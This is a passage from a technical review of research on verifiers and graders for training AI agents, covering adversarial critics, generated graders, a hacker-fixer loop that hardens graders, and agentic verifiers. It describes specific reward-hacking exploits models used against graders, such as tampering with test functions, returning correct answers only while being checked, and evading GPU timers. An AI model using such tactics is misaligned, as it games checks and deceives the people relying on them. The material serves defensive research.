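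About four fifths of this gain came from practice at revising solutions and didn't require a trained verifier. Across both sets of problems, first-attempt success rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator supplied its own feedback. The trained verifier made more difference after 20 rounds of feedback, when success reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for the generator's own feedback.

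An earlier study, *V-STaR* (2024), found no substantial gain from putting a verifier in the training loop for a set of programming problems. The verifier only selected solutions for the next round of training. It may have helped less because it didn't explain the generator's mistakes.

### What the adversary adds

In Wu and Raghunathan's method, the generator gains nothing by fooling the verifier, because its reward is based on the known answer. Bad feedback may waste an attempt, but it can't get a wrong answer rewarded. An adversary is more useful when the verifier's verdict determines the reward, since the generator can then learn to exploit whatever the verifier misses.

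RLAC's comparison of frozen and adapting critics provides some evidence for this. Before training, Qwen3-4B's biographies contained an average of 19.6 correct facts and 12.1 wrong ones. After training with a frozen critic, they contained 17.8 correct and 3.8 wrong, so the generator had avoided some errors by writing fewer facts. With an adapting critic, they contained 21.6 correct and 4.8 wrong. The share of correct facts was about the same with both critics, so the adapting critic's advantage was that the generator wrote more facts at similar accuracy.

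The frozen critic also became much worse at finding errors. Late in training, about 19% of the facts it flagged were wrong, compared with about 40% for the adapting critic. With either critic, roughly 18% of all facts in the test biographies were wrong, so the frozen critic was probably doing little better than picking facts at random.

On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the adapting critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the generator was less clear. It solved 93.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with the adapting critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

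Beigi and colleagues varied λ, which controls how strongly the Hacker tried to avoid detection. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the final model's code gaming from 18.4% to 29.6%, which suggests that the Auditor learned more from a Hacker that tried harder to evade it. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 reduced gaming slightly, to 17.5%, but the share of code that passed hidden tests fell from 38.4% to 35.8%.

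None of these studies trains the same verifier both adversarially and cooperatively on the same task. The results make a reasonable case for an adversary when the generator has an incentive to fool the checker, but they don't show that adversarial training is generally better.

### How joint training goes wrong

One side can improve too quickly for the other to learn. If the Auditor catches every attempt, small changes in the Hacker's behavior don't affect its reward, so the Hacker can't learn which changes help. If the Auditor learns too slowly, it misses new exploits. For the first 200 steps, Beigi and colleagues update the Auditor once for every five Hacker updates. After that, they update it only while the Hacker is evading it. Skipping this initial period raised the final model's code gaming from 18.4% to 25.5%. Using three or ten Hacker updates per Auditor update, instead of five, also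 made the results worse.

Early in training, RLAC had the opposite problem because its critic was too weak. The critic often flagged trivial mistakes or correct facts, and the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 65.3% to 64.1%. That share began to rise only after the critic improved.

A checker can also get worse at stopping old attacks as it learns to stop new ones. The Auditor therefore keeps training on a store of earlier Hacker responses that were hard for it to detect. Reducing this store from 1,000 responses to 250 raised code gaming to 25.0% and sycophancy from 36.4% to 40.7%.

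The attacker may stop attacking if its reward is poorly designed. When Beigi and colleagues gave the Hacker the filtered reward R × A^γ, it could earn a high reward by writing good responses, since these also score highly and look genuine. The Hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, and the final model hacked its reward more often.

Critics may learn to invent faults. Suppose a critic flags a biography of Einstein for giving New York as his birthplace, when the biography doesn't mention his birthplace. A validator that only checked whether Einstein was born in New York would find the claim false and reward the critic. Wu and colleagues therefore have the validator first confirm that the claim appears in the sentence the critic named.

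Replacing the validator's verdicts with random labels lowered the share of correct facts in Qwen3-4B's biographies to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% before training. This shows that rewarding a critic for unreliable accusations can make the generator worse, though random labels aren't quite the same as no validator.

Much agent work has no validator as good as Wikipedia or a reference program. If a critic objects that a patch will be hard to maintain, running the code won't show whether the critic is right. Developers could ask a judge to decide which objections are valid, but the critic would then earn reward for persuading the judge and could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

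## Building and repairing graders made of code

RLAC's validators relied on existing sources, but for most agent tasks somebody first has to write a grader. This is hard even for experienced programmers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. Several teams now have models write the graders, and some have other models attack and repair those graders.

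### Writing a grader before any solution exists

Zhang and colleagues see three problems with the obvious way to build a grader, which is to give a coding agent the task and ask for a test. The agent explores a live environment while it writes, but the grader will have access only to what a run has left behind. Some requirements don't appear in the task, such as a company policy that a customer must confirm a refund before it goes through. And programmers usually find their mistakes by running their code on examples, but the attempts that the grader will check don't exist yet.

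Veritas is a harness that adds three aids to OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness:

- An *evidence header* lists what the grader will receive, for example the agent's messages and the database before and after the run. Every check must rest on something in the list. If the change in the database settles a question, it overrides whatever the agent said.
- A *rule library* holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. The agent searches it and uses only the rules that apply to the task.
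- Nine *authoring principles* tell the agent, among other things, to check results rather than implementation details, and to make each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong.

The agent never sees a reference solution, an official test or anyone's attempt at the task. If the grader it writes crashes or passes something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting environment, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

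One task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, shows what the evidence header does. The database had no record of an identity check, but the conversation included a date of birth. OpenCode's grader accepted the run based on the conversation, while the Veritas grader relied on the database and rejected it.

Zhang and colleagues measure how well a generated grader agrees with the benchmark's official one using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

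κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of attempts on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each one's passes were spread at random over the attempts. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are good, and a generated grader accepts 30 of these and 2 of the bad ones. It is right on 78 attempts, so pₒ is 0.78. If it accepted 32 attempts at random, it would be right on 50 on average, so pₑ is 0.50 and κ is 0.56. A missing verdict counts as an error. All of these results use the model GLM-5.2.

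| Benchmark | Veritas | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (58 tasks) | 0.787 | 0.563 | 0.726 (Claude Code) |
| SWE-bench Verified (138 tasks) | 0.720 | 0.678 | 0.693 (pi) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (33 tasks) | 0.465 | 0.336 | 0.387 (Codex) |
| TB-Science (39 tasks) | 0.548 | 0.474 | 0.474 (OpenCode) |

The team developed Veritas partly on the τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table, so Terminal-Bench and TB-Science are the fairer tests. Veritas's lead is slightly larger on those two. Its lead on SWE-bench means little, because two runs of Veritas on the SWE-bench tasks differed by almost as much (0.720 and 0.741).

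Some harnesses did badly because they often failed to produce a working grader. On Terminal-Bench, the harness pi had the best agreement on the attempts it judged, with a κ of 0.671. But it gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, which reduced its overall κ to 0.048.

The authoring principles mattered most. Without them, Veritas's κ on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, far below that of OpenCode alone. The agent still had the evidence header and the rule library, and it used them to write more checks, which rejected more correct work. Even with the principles, Veritas's graders were too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

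Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Veritas beat each vendor's harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex harness did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

All of these figures use the official graders as ground truth, although Zhang and colleagues first removed tasks whose graders failed their checks. They tested the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench on altered versions of the reference solution, such as one with a step missing. The official grader separated correct from faulty versions on 89 tasks. On 33 others it accepted at least one faulty version, and on average it rejected about half of the faulty versions. On the remaining 24 it gave the same result for a correct run as for doing nothing. If the checks missed a flaw in an official grader, a generated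 grader that was rightly stricter would be scored as wrong.

### Graders that reject everything

Yin and colleagues ran their generated graders on 4,993 hidden solutions, about 22 per task. These were 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid alternatives, 2,629 ordinary mistakes and 798 deliberate attacks. A model's score is the percentage of valid solutions that its graders accept, plus the percentage of invalid ones that they reject, minus 100. A perfect set of graders scores 100, and graders that always give the same verdict score 0.

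The 19 models scored between 10.6 and 62.1, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scoring highest. Its graders rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions and passed 7.4% of the attacks, but they accepted only 67.4% of valid solutions. Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Averaged over the models, graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions on tasks that involved calling the right tools, 40.2% on tasks that involved patching code and 27.7% on tasks that involved changing the state of an environment.

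Most of these false rejections came from graders that failed every solution to their task. In detailed records for nine of the models, such graders produced 88% to 96% of each model's false rejections. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the graders rejected everything, so the other two thirds must have rejected only a few percent of valid solutions.

A grader that rejects everything wastes a task but probably does little direct damage in GRPO training, because equal rewards within a group give GRPO no training signal. A grader that accepts most solutions but rejects one legitimate approach may do more harm, because training would teach the model to avoid that approach.

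Yin and colleagues read the code of 16 faulty GPT-6 Astra graders and found that each contained a condition the task didn't impose. For example, a grader for a retail task had to find three office items in an order, but its list of keywords left out headphones, so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions.

The agents had tested their graders before submitting them, but the tests missed these faults. In eight cases, the agent tried only solutions that the grader's mistaken condition allowed. One grader for a Django bug rejected any patch that changed certain files, including some that a correct fix could change. The agent's own sample fix changed a different file, so the fix passed. In the other eight cases, the agent submitted the grader without ever seeing a correct solution pass.

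A higher reasoning setting didn't help GPT-6 Astra. Its overall score changed by about one point or less, and it was much more likely to use up its 20 trial runs, often before it had written a grader to test. The harness mattered more. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 54.0 in the common harness to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result of any combination, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. With the same model, Codex had compared well with Veritas, so neither paper's ranking of harnesses is likely to hold in general.

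### Throwing out tasks with bad graders

A developer with plenty of tasks can discard those with doubtful graders. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company did this for Beam, a language model trained with over 100 million attempts at tasks. At that volume, an exploit that the model produces once in a million attempts would turn up about 100 times.

For software tasks, agents took past changes to real projects and wrote a grader for each one. The grader had to fail the project before the change and pass it afterwards. Two judges then checked for opposite errors. One looked for tests that demanded something the task didn't specify. Where possible, it wrote a reasonable alternative solution and showed that the grader rejected it. The other listed the task's requirements before seeing the hidden tests, then tried to find incomplete solutions that would pass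 them.

For terminal tasks, Reflection AI required each grader to pass the reference-solution and do-nothing tests in all five runs. It then gave an adversarial agent a list of known kinds of reward hack and had it attack each grader. The company removed every task the agent exploited, and removed more when new hacks appeared during training. Together, all its filters, including those for difficulty and duplicates, reduced several million tasks to nearly one million.

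Discarding a task is safer than repairing it hastily, but it can skew the set of tasks that remain. Tasks with simple, exact answers are more likely to be kept because they are easier to grade securely. Reflection AI also discarded terminal tasks that a strong model couldn't solve in a set number of attempts, because it couldn't easily tell very hard tasks from broken ones. A benchmark with 89 tasks can't lose many this way and remain useful.

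### The hacker-fixer loop

Zeng and colleagues keep the task and repair its grader. They divide a task into four parts: the instruction, the environment where the agent works, the grader, and a list of the output files that pass from the agent to the grader. The loop can change everything except the instruction. It works as follows:

1. Isolate the grader. A program runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and notes which files it changes, which gives a first version of the output list. From then on, the grader runs in a fresh container that receives only the files on the list. A solver with access to the reference solution checks that the task still works, and tasks that fail this check drop out.
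2. Attack. A model called the hacker reads the grader's code and gets three attempts to earn full marks without doing the task. A judge decides whether a successful attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
3. Patch. A model called the fixer studies the exploit and changes the grader, the environment or the output list to block it.
4. Review the patch. A reviewer model rejects any patch that weakens a meaningful check or changes what counts as completing the task.
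5. Replay known good solutions. All of them have to pass.
6. Solve the task afresh. A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the grader attempts the task and has to pass.
7. Accept or reject. An accepted patch becomes the target of the next attack, and the new solution joins those in step 5. After a rejection, the fixer tries again with an explanation of what went wrong.

Steps 2 to 7 repeat up to 15 times. The loop stops early if all three attacks fail against a grader that it has already repaired.

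Step 6 can catch mistakes that step 5 misses. In one task, the agent had to write a program that classifies images. A patch shortened the output list, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The fresh solver then wrote a correct program that depended on a file no longer on the list. The program failed, so the loop rejected the patch. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its new checks.

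### Results on Terminal-Bench

Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than GPT-5.6 Sol, to harden 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They then tested the graders with agents that hadn't taken part in the loop. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt, with three attempts per task in each condition. The hints were publicly documented exploits.

| Version of the grader | Honest success | Attack, no hints | Attack, with hints | Attack, reading the grader |
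|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation accounts for about two thirds of the improvement against attacks without hints. It does almost nothing against an attacker that can read the grader, where nearly all of the improvement comes from the repairs. More than half of that improvement came in the first two rounds.

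The remaining weaknesses are concentrated in certain tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same 63.1% chance of success, Opus 5 would have broken about 95% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. It broke 71.6%, and about 88% of its attempts on those tasks succeeded. The loop therefore seems to have secured some graders, at least against three attempts, but left others easy to break.

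Honest success fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about six attempts out of 306, which could easily be chance. But this drop measures false rejections only indirectly. Opus 5's usual solutions still pass, but the grader may reject other valid ones, which is what Yin and colleagues tested for with their alternatives.

### What each part of the loop contributes

Zeng and colleagues also ran the loop with one or more parts removed. These results are again for Opus 5, per attempt.

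| Version of the loop | Honest success | Attack, no hints | Attack, reading the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Hacker can't read the grader | 93.8% | 25.8% | 91.2% |
| Output list never changes | 93.8% | 24.2% | 86.6% |
| Grader not isolated | 91.2% | 33.3% | 92.8% |
| No replay of known solutions | 87.6% | 9.5% | 65.7% |
| No fresh solver | 91.5% | 9.8% | 73.2% |
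| No patch review | 93.5% | 13.7% | 66.3% |
| No validation at all | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

When the hacker couldn't read the grader's code, the loop produced graders that were about twice as easy to exploit for an attacker who also had no access to the code. It therefore helps to give the hacker information that the eventual attacker may not have. Without that access, the loop cost $0.54 per task instead of $1.45, presumably because the hacker ran out of ideas early.

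An example from the earlier version of the loop, by Zhong and colleagues, shows how letting hackers read the grader helps them find exploits. KernelBench scores a program by how much faster it runs than a reference program, so a hacker can cheat by slowing the reference down. On one task, hackers that could read the grader did this twice, while hackers that couldn't read it never did so in 49 attempts.

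Without isolation, attacks that used public exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time. The fixer could keep adding checks, but the agent could interfere with the programs that ran them.

The version with no validation had the lowest attack success rates, but only because it also rejected much more honest work. Most of the extra rejections appeared within two rounds, when the success rate for honest work had already dropped to 74.8%.

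The three validation steps seem to overlap. Removing all of them lowered honest success by 20 points, but removing only the replay lowered it by less than 4, and removing either of the others caused no measurable drop. The image classifier example shows that the fresh solver can catch a bad patch, but its separate effect on honest success across the whole benchmark is too small to detect.

### One repair or many

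The loop searches for new exploits after each repair. Collecting many exploits first and fixing them together takes less compute. Zeng and colleagues tested this method by running up to 45 attacks on each isolated grader, then giving the fixer up to 15 successful ones for a single repair.

When Opus 5 could read the grader, its success rate was 83.3% after the single repair with validation and 63.1% after the full loop. Without validation, the single repair gave a rate of 72.5%, but honest success fell to 83.0%. The validated repair is the fairer comparison with the loop, which also validates its repairs.

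The loop also cost about six times as much, which may explain some of its advantage. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the loop had already reached 76.8% after two rounds, with at most six attacks per task.

The grader for a bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, shows what a single repair can miss. At first, submitted files could replace the project's tests. The single repair and the loop both fixed this by adding tests that the agent couldn't change. But these tests relied on a comparison function from a shared library, and a submission could tamper with that function. Only the loop found this problem, because it attacked the repaired grader. Its later rounds found more exploits, including made-up answers for the known test cases and programs that ended the tests early. In the final evaluation, Opus 5 beat the single-repair grader in all three attempts and the loop's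 grader in none.

### GPU programs and generated tasks

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment on 53 KernelBench tasks, using GPT-5.6 Terra for the repairs, and on 155 automatically generated terminal tasks from SETA, using Luna. These are the results for Opus 5.

| | Original | Isolated | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, honest success | 98.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| KernelBench, attack without hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
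| KernelBench, attack reading the grader | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA, honest success | 95.3% | 96.3% | 90.3% |
| SETA, attack without hints | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA, attack reading the grader | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

A KernelBench grader has to run the submitted program to time it, so putting the grader in a separate container isn't enough. The researchers also moved the timing outside the process that runs the program, and this stopped nearly all attacks by models that couldn't read the grader.

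The graders may still be insecure despite the zero in the table. Zhong and colleagues had also reported that success rates on KernelBench dropped to 0%, from 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 61% for Claude Opus 4.7, with attackers that couldn't read the grader. The later experiment also gave 0% under that condition, but Opus 5 succeeded in 81.1% of attempts once it could read the grader's code.

One KernelBench task shows how the attacks change. After several repairs, the hacker submitted a program that gave correct answers when the grader was checking them, but wrong answers that took less computation when the grader was timing it. The fixer had the grader check every timed answer. The hacker then computed the answer once and reused it, so the fixer supplied a new input for each run. The next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the grader as robust. Opus 5 later beat the grader by running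 the computation on a processor that the timer didn't measure.

KernelBench tasks share most of their grading code, so a repair for one often works for others. In the later version of the loop, hackers and fixers working on different tasks share notes. The earlier version shared the patches themselves, and the final grader for one task consisted entirely of code written for 13 other tasks. That version also produced a serious false rejection. To save time, Zhong and colleagues tested the KernelBench patches only on the reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling programs that the reference didn't use.

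The repairs reduced honest success most on SETA, where it fell by 5 points for Opus 5 and by 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Can weaker models harden graders against stronger ones?

Zeng and colleagues argue that developers can use today's models to prepare graders for more capable ones, and their results partly support this. Across the three benchmarks, Opus 5 could exploit 295 of the 310 original tasks without hints. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of these. The work was also cheap, at an estimated $1.45 to $4.42 per task, not counting some of the judging and review.

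The weaker model has several advantages over its future opponent. It can read the grader, attack it repeatedly and use a working exploit to guide repairs. A model that is weaker overall also isn't necessarily worse at writing graders, since Terra and Sol both scored 52.9 on VerifierBench. But the gap between a current model and one released two years later could be much wider than any in these experiments.

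The tests also covered only tasks that the weaker model could already solve, at least with the reference solution as a hint. The fresh-solver check depends on this, because if a task is too hard for the solver, a failure doesn't show whether the patch is too strict. Developers could use a stronger solver, but the hardest tasks would then require the same models that the graders are supposed to withstand.

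The importance of the 63.1% figure depends on what an agent can learn about its grader. Zhong and colleagues designed their loop for agents that see only the instruction and the working environment, as is usual in training and evaluation. The 12.1% figure is more relevant to those agents. But many benchmarks publish their graders, and an agent in training learns from every pass and fail, so over enough attempts it may discover a weakness without reading the code.

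The attack success rates also depend on the judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified the rewarded attacks, including its own, as exploits or honest solutions. If it made the same mistakes before and after hardening, the improvement would still be real even if the exact percentages were wrong. But the exploits that survive hardening may be subtler, and if Sol misclassified more of them, the improvement would look larger than it was. Inside the loop, a similar mistake would keep an exploit from reaching the fixer.

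Nobody has yet shown that these graders lead to better training. Zeng and colleagues leave this to future work, as do Zhang and colleagues for Veritas. Lowering the attack success rate might only delay reward hacking, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one flaw in a judge and the model went on to exploit another. To test whether repaired graders improve training, researchers could train the same agent once with the original graders and once with the repaired ones, then evaluate both resulting agents with checks that neither run had used.

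## Verifiers that inspect the agent's work themselves

A grader written before the run has to cover every attempt the agent might make. A verifier that is itself an agent can inspect the actual attempt by opening its files, running its programs and looking for a case that breaks them. This takes far longer than reading a record of the run and doesn't always produce better verdicts.

### Scoring a run from its record

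Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, give a language model the records of two runs and ask it to score each from 1 to 20. Their method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, whereas an ordinary judge would report only the most likely score. Suppose the model gives the score 20 a probability of 60% for one run and 80% for the other, with the remaining probability on 19. An ordinary judge would score both runs 20, while the averages are 19.6 and 19.8.

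In one test, two agents each rewrote a slow database query. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish on the real database and compared the results. The other skipped this comparison, and its query was wrong. An ordinary judge with a five-point scale tied the two runs in 88 of 100 repeats and scored the correct one higher in the other 12. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the number of correct choices to about 56. Using the averaged score on the 20-point scale raised it to 77.

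On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Kwok and colleagues used the method to choose among five GPT-5.5 runs per task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Always choosing the best run would have raised it to 92.1%, so the method achieved about 38% of the possible gain.

They also average over repeated evaluations, which reduces random noise but not systematic error. A judge that misreads `format` in the crashing Django patch would probably give it a high score every time.

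### Turning a patch into checks

Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier system replaces the score with a *certificate* that lists the agent's claims, the checks on them, the evidence and a verdict. An ordinary program coordinates language models in six separate roles, and only the program can award a pass.

Suppose the system receives the crashing Django patch. The *extractor* reads the task, the record of the run and the agent's final answer, then writes the agent's argument as a graph. An arrow from one claim to another means that the second relies on the first. The claim that `format(476, "04d")` returns "0476" supports the claim that the last two characters are "76", which supports the final claim that the bug is fixed. The graph also includes the recorded tool calls, each with a digital fingerprint of its result, so the agent's summary can't change the record of what happened. The extractor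 finishes before any check runs, so the results of the checks can't influence which claims it lists.

The *compiler* turns each claim into required checks. For the agent's intermediate claims, it can use the record and the files. For the final claim, it gets only the task and basic information about the starting files, because the agent's account might lead it to accept an easier goal, such as passing the existing tests. For the Django bug, the compiler might require that the year 476 print as 76 and that later years print as before. It marks each requirement as a "must" if the task makes it mandatory and as a "should" otherwise.

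The *critic* then attacks the list as too weak or too strict. If the only required test used the year 1976, the critic could point out that a patch that just drops the first two digits would pass. If the list required a change to one particular file, the critic could describe a correct fix in another file. The compiler can repair the list after an attack, and the exchange lasts up to four rounds. If an attack still stands at the end, the claim remains unverified.

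### Turning checks into a verdict

Three more roles handle each check. The *oracle* proposes a procedure, such as calling the patched function with the year 476. The *executor* runs it and saves the resulting error. The *judger* decides whether the procedure tests the requirement and whether the executor ran it properly, and can order up to three reruns. In this case, the judger should check that the patch, not a broken Django installation, caused the crash.

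The coordinating program then applies a fixed rule to the checks on the final claim.

| Verdict | When it applies | Django example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every check holds, on conclusive evidence | 476 prints as 76, and all the other tests pass |
| Supported | Every check holds, but some evidence is limited | A model checked one requirement only by reading the code |
| Partial | Some checks are impossible to run, and the rest hold | One test needs a file that is missing from the saved environment |
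| Unverified | A check fails to finish, or all the evidence comes from the agent's record | The record shows a passing test, but nobody has tested the delivered code |
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a "must" requirement fails | 476 crashes the function |

Missing evidence can therefore lower a verdict but never produce a pass. The rule also protects good work from weak objections. A suspicion about `format` based on reading the code isn't enough to refute the patch, but the crash is. Since the final verdict doesn't depend on the agent's intermediate claims, a correct patch can pass even if the agent's argument for it was wrong.

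### Choosing among finished runs

Sun and colleagues tested the system on five runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The runs came from a dataset released with LLM-as-a-Verifier. The dataset contains only records, so the researchers replayed the commands to rebuild the files. All five runs passed on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of run mattered on only 36.

| Verifier | All 89 tasks | The 36 tasks where choice matters |
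|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, same model | 74 | 24 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier, best published version | about 78 | about 28 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | 80 | 30 |
| Perfect choice | 86 | 36 |

The six-task lead probably overstates the advantage of inspecting the work. Both systems used GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't provide the probabilities of its scores, so LLM-as-a-Verifier ran without its main feature. The best published version, which used that feature with a different model, was only about two tasks behind.

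The scoring rule may also favor Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counts as a success if any of the top-ranked runs passes, and a system with five verdicts is more likely to produce ties than one with numerical scores. If a good run and a bad one tie for first place, the rule gives full credit, but a user who picked one at random would get the good run only half the time. Sun and colleagues describe the tie-breaking rule in two different ways, so it is unclear how many ties remained.

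The six failures had three causes:

- On two tasks, the system verified a bad run because it used something the agent had changed as its standard of correctness. In one database-recovery task, for example, it relied on the database that the agent itself had repaired.
- On two tasks, it refuted the only good run because it read the instructions too literally. One of these runs had imported a standard Python module that the instructions didn't name.
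- On two tasks, it couldn't run the decisive checks. One check needed an image-processing model that the sandbox couldn't run. Every run on these tasks was left unverified.

GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger verifier model than GPT-5.6 Luna, avoided some other errors but not all of these. In a document-ranking task, Luna treated the agent's own ranking as proof that it was right, while Terra declined to verify it. But Terra also accepted the faulty database recovery and rejected the run with the extra import.

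### A wrong program with full marks

One refutation exposed a gap in the benchmark's tests. The task was to compute the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and the corresponding eigenvector faster than a standard library does. An eigenvector v of a matrix A satisfies Av = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. For a 2×2 matrix with top row (a, b), the agent's program used the vector (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic.

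However, computers round large numbers. The executor tried 4,083 matrices and found one where a was about −5.4 × 10²³. Numbers of that size are about 67 million apart in the computer's format, while λ and a differed by less than one. The program therefore computed λ − a as zero and returned a vector that failed the task's stated test. Another formula passed the test on the same matrix.

The benchmark gave the program full marks, but it had tested correctness on only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Its speed test used 100 more per size but didn't check the answers. Sun and colleagues call the program a case of reward hacking. Their interpretation has some support, since the agent had seen a similar failure in its own stress test and left the code unchanged, but the fault could also be an ordinary bug.

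### Checking while the agent works

The same system can check claims during a run. The agent submits claims as it works, and the verifier tests them in the background and returns any counterexample with the agent's next call. The final claim has to wait for a verdict. On two of the experiment's three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without a certificate had to continue, up to three times per final claim.

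Sun and colleagues ran the same agent with and without the verifier. FrontierMath is a set of hard math problems. In CyberGym, agents must find inputs that crash a vulnerable program but not its repaired version. The p-values are from exact sign tests on the published counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without verifier | Solved with verifier | Only with / only without | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
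| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 / 0 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 / 6 | 0.05 |
| CyberGym, subset | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 / 3 | 0.06 |
| All three | 149 | 108 | 129 | 30 / 9 | 0.001 |

The sign test uses only the tasks that the agent solved in one condition but not the other. If the verifier made no difference, each of these 39 tasks would be equally likely to be solved only with it or only without it, and a split as uneven as 30 to 9 would occur only about once in 1,000 experiments. The combined result is therefore good evidence of an improvement, although no benchmark's result is convincing alone. The agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the nine tasks it solved only without the verifier could reflect ordinary variation or cases where the verifier misled it.

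On one FrontierMath problem, the agent first gave the same wrong answer with and without the verifier. The answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical comparison to detect. The verifier refuted it with a mathematical argument, and the agent then found the right answer.

Live checking made runs take about ten times as long, and a plain agent given that much time, or several attempts, might also have solved more tasks. CyberGym is a partial exception because both conditions had the same two-hour limit per task, but the verifier still used additional computation. Sun and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with equal computation and tests of which parts of the system matter.

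Checking finished runs is slow too. Generating one of the Terminal-Bench runs took about three minutes and cost two cents, but certifying it took tens of minutes. LLM-as-a-Verifier made about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds. A delay of tens of minutes may be acceptable for a patch that will wait overnight for review, but not for a customer waiting for a refund.

### When ten attempts agree

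Many office tasks have no tests. In *VERIHARNESS*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) study work such as reports and spreadsheets, using the same model as both generator and verifier. The verifier compares ten attempts at each task and checks their claims against the source files.

Voting among an agent's attempts at a task would be unreliable. The researchers examined 1,692 claims from a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, using ten attempts per task by Claude Opus 4.8. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common value was right only 47% of the time, although at least one attempt had the right value 74% of the time.

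VeriHarness therefore divides the work between two investigators. Suppose the task asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts give the figure in a draft report, $100 million, and a third gives the figure in the final report, $120 million. The *disagreement resolver* checks the documents' history and finds that the final report replaced the draft. The *consensus challenger* looks for errors that all the attempts share and finds that the currency should be euros. A fresh session of the model then reviews both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and corrects it to €120 million, which none of the attempts had given.

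These are the average scores on five benchmarks.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Agent with the same tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 62.7 | 63.1 |

A verifier agent that could open the files and run programs did about as well as LLM-as-a-Verifier, which only read the attempts. Access to the files helped much more when the verifier also had a procedure for deciding what to check. Ugare and Chandra found something similar for code, where access to the repository barely helped Claude Opus 4.5 until the model also had to fill in a template.

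The procedure includes a library of 18 "skills", short instructions about how particular kinds of work go wrong. Without them, the gain from choosing and revising shrank by about a third. The model could also write its own skills after seeing graded failures on other tasks, and these worked better than the human-written ones on the two benchmarks where the researchers tested them.

Some of the graders were language models, and on one benchmark the grader was Opus 4.8, which was also one of the verifiers. Preferences shared by the grader and verifier could inflate those scores, but they can't explain the gains of 4.9 and 4.2 points on a spreadsheet benchmark scored by comparing cells with a reference workbook.

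Choosing an attempt cost $1.44 per task with Gemini and $3.92 with Opus. Choosing and then revising one cost about three times as much. The attempts themselves probably cost more, since Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 of them, or nearly $40 for every ten.

### Errors that generator and verifier share

The consensus challenger had limited success. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing with VeriHarness improved the score by 6.1 points where the ten attempts disagreed but by only 0.6 where they agreed. The challenger never rejected a value that all ten had right, but it approved many shared errors. In about 70% of these, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the mistake came in a later step.

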